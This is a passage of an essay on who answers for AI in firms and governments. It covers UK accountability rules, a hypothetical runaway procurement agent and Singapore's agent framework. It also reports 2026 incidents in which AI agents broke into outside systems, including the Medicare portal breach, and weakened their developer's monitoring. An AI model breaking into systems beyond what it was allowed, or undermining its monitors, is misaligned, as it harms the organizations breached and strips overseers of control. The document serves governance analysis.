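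The government is now loosening the regime. The Treasury's plans, published in April 2026 as *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, aim to halve the burden on firms. Some senior managers would no longer need approval in advance, though they would keep the same duties. The government would repeal the detailed law on statements of responsibilities and let the regulators write their own rules. It would also drop the law that makes firms certify each year that less senior staff are fit for their jobs. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the bill had its first reading in the House of Lords on May 19.

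When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a firm can use a stand-in without approval for 12 weeks. Firms used to need approval by the end of that time, but the FCA has already changed the rule so that firms only have to apply by then. Someone no regulator has vetted could therefore hold the post for longer, although Silicon Valley Bank's eight months without a chief risk officer would still be hard to justify.

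The Treasury's plans keep the core of the regime and rest largely on the views of the industry that has to comply with it. Most of the 58 responses to its consultation supported change, but a small minority warned that accountability below the top level would weaken. That concern matters for deployed models because the people who first notice a fault are rarely senior managers.

### Scapegoats and paperwork

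Critics of personal liability worry that an organization will blame one person for a failure that many people caused. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The human closest to an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

The TSB case gives some support to the worry that a named person becomes a scapegoat. The new owner wanted its savings, the whole board considered the evidence, and another senior manager shared responsibility for outsourcing. Abarca had also been instrumental in postponing the first migration date, which suggests he wasn't indifferent to the risk. Yet the PRA fined TSB itself £18.9 million, more than 230 times his fine, and most of its findings against him concern his own failures rather than other people's. It identified particular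 things he should have done, within duties he had held in writing for two years.

The charge would be much stronger if he'd had no power to delay the move. He had already helped postpone it once, so he could have pressed for another delay or at least asked for another week of tests. By contrast, suppose a bank named a compliance manager as answerable for its chatbot but let only the head of the product team switch it off. Fining the compliance manager after the chatbot gave wrong fee advice for twelve days would teach other managers to refuse the job.

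The paperwork objection has better support. The memo recommending that TSB go ahead ran to 972 pages, and outside consultants had produced more than 40 reports. Each department head signed a statement that the department was ready. According to the PRA, these statements were identical, except for Abarca's extra paragraph about SABIS. A board learns very little about any department when every executive signs the same words. Several firms similarly complained to the Treasury that the yearly certificates for less senior staff were a formality.

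Personal liability can make this worse, because an executive who fears a fine has a reason to collect letters. The TSB decision also gives executives a reason to test those letters, since the PRA punished Abarca for relying on one without testing it. A cautious executive may still respond by asking for a longer letter. Boards could discourage this by first asking for a one-page list of open faults and unfinished tests.

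An executive's lack of knowledge is harder to remedy when the product is an AI model. An engineer can tell an executive whether a supplier has tested a data center, but nobody can fully explain why a language model gives one customer the right fee and another the wrong one. So "reasonable steps" can't mean understanding every answer. It could mean making sure that someone samples the answers, that bad results reach the executive quickly and that someone can restrict the model the same day, but executives can't be sure until a regulator says so.

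### Who answers for AI?

British lawmakers noticed this uncertainty. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) criticized the regulators for doing too little about the risks of AI. The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need before relying on an AI system. In its reply, the FCA pointed to a 2024 update on how the existing rules apply, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

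The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned on AI in retail finance, followed in July. It left the Senior Managers Regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. But CMS's *The Mills Review* reports that the review called for the FCA to clarify how the regime applies as AI becomes more autonomous.

The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on October 19. They cover governance and accountability, among other subjects, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The lawyer David Rundle thought they did little to clarify what regulators expect, as Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reported in November. So British executives know that responsibility for AI stays with the firm and its senior managers, but they know much less about what they must do to meet it.

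The regulators have also declined to create a separate senior post for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that responsibility therefore tends to fall on the chief operating officer. That person usually has real power over technology, including the power to switch it off, but also has cost-cutting targets that an AI system may help to meet.

Many companies have appointed a chief AI officer. In a 2025 survey by IBM, 26% of organizations had one, up from 11% two years earlier. Of these officers, 57% reported directly to the chief executive or the board, and a similar share had come from inside the company. IBM sells AI services and so has an interest in the trend, and a count of job titles doesn't show who can stop a model. Still, an officer who reports directly to the chief executive has more access than many hospital committees or bank validators do.

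The difficulty is that companies also hire these officers to get results from AI. IBM found that 61% of them controlled their organization's AI budget, and they generally have to show that the spending pays off. The US government gives its own chief AI officers a similar mix of duties. Under a 2025 White House memo, they promote the use of AI in their agencies and can also waive some required safeguards for high-impact systems if they explain why in writing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has had a comparable conflict when the same person also led research. Abarca had one too, because he had to deliver TSB's migration and also tell the board whether it was ready.

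## Who owns an AI agent that works across departments?

A named executive is easiest to hold responsible when the whole problem falls within that person's area, as most of the TSB migration fell within Abarca's. An AI agent can fall within several areas at once. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents as systems that plan, decide and act over several steps to reach a user's goal. Unlike a credit model, which produces a score that a loan officer can ignore, an agent can send the letter, change the customer's record or pay the invoice itself.

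An agent's behavior depends on more than its model. IMDA distinguishes an agent's *action-space*, what its tools and permissions let it do, from its *autonomy*, how much it can decide for itself about how to act. Different departments may control the two. If an IT administrator gives an agent write access to a database it could previously only read, the agent can do new kinds of damage, even though the vendor hasn't updated the model and the department using the agent hasn't asked for the change.

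Damage can also build up faster. A bank that reviews a loan model once a year, or a hospital that checks a model once a month, assumes that a fault won't do too much harm between reviews. An agent may act thousands of times in that interval. Switching it off doesn't undo the emails it has sent or the orders it has placed, so repairing the fault includes reversing the agent's actions where that is still possible.

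### A night of wrong orders

Suppose a hotel chain buys its supplies through an AI agent. A vendor provides the agent, IT configured it and connected it to the chain's systems, and the finance department uses it. The agent reads stock levels from the warehouse system and can place orders below $5,000 without approval.

One Thursday afternoon, the warehouse staff switch 240 products from counting single items to counting boxes. The 3,000 bars of soap on the shelves, in boxes of 100, now appear as 30. The agent compares 30 with the required minimum of 1,000 and orders more soap, then makes the same mistake with the other products. Between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. it places 240 orders averaging $3,500, or $840,000 in total. The table assigns the five tasks of ownership the way many companies might.

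| Task | Usual holder | What goes wrong that night |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Finance | Finance has gone home, and IT's dashboard shows an agent running without errors |
| Judging | Finance | Finance could see that spending is high, but only the warehouse staff know the units have changed |
| Repairing | Vendor for the agent, IT for its settings, warehouse for the data | Each can show that its own part worked as intended |
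| Stopping | IT, which controls the agent's account | The engineer on duty can disable the account but doesn't know the orders are wrong |
| Answering for the outcome | Head of finance | The head of finance has to explain $840,000 of orders but controlled neither the data nor the account |

SR 11-7 generally made the business unit the owner of its model, which here would be finance. (Its replacement doesn't cover agentic AI.) But finance needs the warehouse to warn it before changing how the data work, and IT to disable the agent on request at any hour. The engineer on duty should also be able to stop the agent on suspicion, without proof that the orders are wrong. Otherwise, the safest choice for the engineer is to wait until finance arrives in the morning.

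A person could approve every order, but 240 approvals at a minute each would take four hours, and the approver would probably soon stop reading them. A limit on total spending would take less staff time. If the agent could commit only $50,000 a night without approval, it would have stopped after 14 orders, within 45 minutes. Finance may dislike such a limit because it would sometimes delay orders the hotels need, so someone outside finance should help set it.

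### Six German officials

Most organizations usually approve projects at set moments, one department at a time. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) examines whether this approach suits AI agents, drawing on interviews with six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency.

In these agencies, separate units or individuals handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and many could veto a project. Project teams consulted them at specific points, such as when they started a project, used a new kind of data or added a feature. Oversight generally wasn't continuous after a system was approved. Only one official knew of a body in their organization with formal authority over AI.

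The hotel chain would have the same problem. Its data protection officer and its security team could both have been right to approve the agent, and neither would have expected to be told that the warehouse now counts soap in boxes. Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents produce far too many events for a department to consult a separate unit about each one. They would give more of the daily oversight to the departments that use the agents but keep some central oversight, partly because working with an agent can influence the judgment of the people supervising it.

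Officials often said it was hard to work across departments and settle who was responsible for what. Projects went better when a steering team included governance staff from the start, or when AI specialists from different units kept in touch informally.

Relations with the units that held vetoes were often adversarial. Some officials described "self-censorship", in which teams cut back a project before compliance staff saw it. This can be good if the team drops a risky feature. But it also means a reviewer with a strong veto may hear less about what a department really wants to do, which matters because an agent's permissions are easy to widen later.

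The study is small, and the officials came from a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues. They mainly described older digital projects, so the conclusions about agents are largely inferred, though plausible.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government launched its governance framework for AI agents at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised it in May after more than 60 companies commented. Compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes.

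IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity and tying that identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A central system should issue the identities and track them and their permissions. Such a system is much like a bank's model inventory and lets the organization find and remove agents it no longer needs. Tying an agent to another agent looks weak, because someone still has to answer for the supervising agent, and a department is a vaguer owner than a named person.

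IMDA's advice on permissions is stronger. An agent should get only the access its task requires, and users shouldn't be able to give it more authority than they have. If nobody in the hotel chain's finance department may commit $840,000 in a night, the agent shouldn't be able to either. IMDA prefers to build such limits into the software, because an agent can bypass or "forget" a written instruction.

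High-stakes or hard-to-reverse actions, such as payments, should require human approval. IMDA also suggests monitoring how often approvers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. Someone who approves every request within two seconds probably isn't reading them.

The framework includes an example from Dayos, which uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. The agent resolves about 60% of them alone, including password resets, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos sells the platform that the agent runs on, so the example is partly an advertisement, but the sorting makes sense. Auditing a sample is enough for password resets because the company can reverse a mistake. The hotel chain's orders would belong in the group that needs approval, at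 least above some total.

IMDA also sketches how to divide responsibility within an organization. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and monitor them, security staff set basic protections, and users report problems. PwC Singapore uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use, a technology risk team advises on controls, the unit that built the system monitors changes to the model, and staff check the drafts before using them. This division of labor is clear, but the case is easy because a bad draft does no harm until somebody relies on it.

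The framework has the same gap as the Joint Commission's guidance for hospitals. IMDA tells organizations to design ways of taking a malfunctioning agent offline, but its list of team responsibilities doesn't include deciding when to do so. The security staff come closest, because they respond to incidents. But nobody had attacked anything at the hotel chain, so its security staff might not have considered the orders their problem.

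Agents from vendors are harder to supervise because the deployer may not see what they do. IMDA advises deployers to ask for records of which tools an agent used, and to give the agent a narrower job if the vendor can't supply them. By default, the drug company MSD keeps vendors' agents inside the vendors' own platforms, where the vendors have tested them. Even good records may not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current agents may not let investigators trace what happened, especially when several agents work together. OpenAI has also reported that some of its agents weakened the company's monitoring of them.

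Other authorities have begun to address agents. The OCC's November framework for US banks covers much the same topics as Singapore's, including how to suspend a system. France's data protection authority has published a note on agents and personal data, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

### Agents on other people's systems

The hotel chain could settle its problem internally, but during 2026 OpenAI's agents got into the systems of organizations that had never agreed to use them. On July 24, after the Hugging Face breach that month, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, published a notice about the opportunities and risks of such agents. An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website five weeks earlier, but the government didn't learn of it until September.

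OpenAI was slow to make some of these incidents public. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company hadn't disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Later that month, OpenAI published six more incidents, the first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). The company also introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

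By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In October it disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but didn't discover or disclose those two until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

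The delays in discovering these incidents are more informative than the number of incidents. OpenAI ran the agents and had the records, yet it often found out late, and the organizations whose systems were involved found out later still. The numbers don't show that OpenAI's agents behave worse than other companies', because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents, and Anthropic has disclosed comparable ones.

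### The Medicare breach

The Australian case is the best documented because the government had to publish nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses these messages to reconstruct the events. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal of another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

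| Date in 2026 | Days after the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | 0 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| August 12, at the latest | 54 | OpenAI's security team records the breach after a review covering billions of past runs |
| September 10 | 83 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| September 11 | 84 | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily check |
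| September 15 | 88 | They confirm that the portal has a weakness |
| September 19 | 92 | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |

OpenAI had built the agent and was running it, so it couldn't say that a vendor or a customer should have been watching. In its email, OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability" in the portal. It did explain that its own model had used the weakness, said it had found no evidence that the model had seen personal information, and offered to brief the agency. But it sent the email to a public inbox, a channel suited to outsiders reporting a flaw, not to a company whose own agent had exploited one.

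The Australian government then had its own ownership problem. Security staff did their job by treating the email as a possible technical fault, but nobody was responsible for asking what it meant that an AI agent had done this. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not novel incidents like this one. The review called OpenAI's timing and method of disclosure "inadequate". The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

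It isn't clear that anyone had a legal duty to tell the government. California's SB 53 mainly requires companies to report incidents involving deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers. The Medicare breach doesn't seem to fit, and the report would have gone to California anyway. According to Services Australia's plans, the agency couldn't compel other organizations to report breaches involving credentials it had issued. The federal auditor recommended closer notification for breaches involving Medicare numbers, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. But as far as OpenAI could tell, its agent hadn't taken any Medicare numbers.

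White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to members of parliament in October and described new internal measures. On November 10 the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. One was to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this doesn't yet create a duty to report or set a start date.

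A deadline would solve only part of the problem. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of recording the breach, Services Australia would have heard 26 days sooner, but the first 54 days would still have passed. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident may even discourage it from searching its old records carefully.

The government's other plans would help more with those 54 days. It wants a dedicated AI safety regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that the company didn't take reasonable steps to prevent. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody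 should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The offence would give companies a reason to watch their agents more closely, but because it would apply to the company as a whole, OpenAI would still have to decide which of its staff should watch them.

The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The Australian Computer Society wants it to specify the skills required of people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents.
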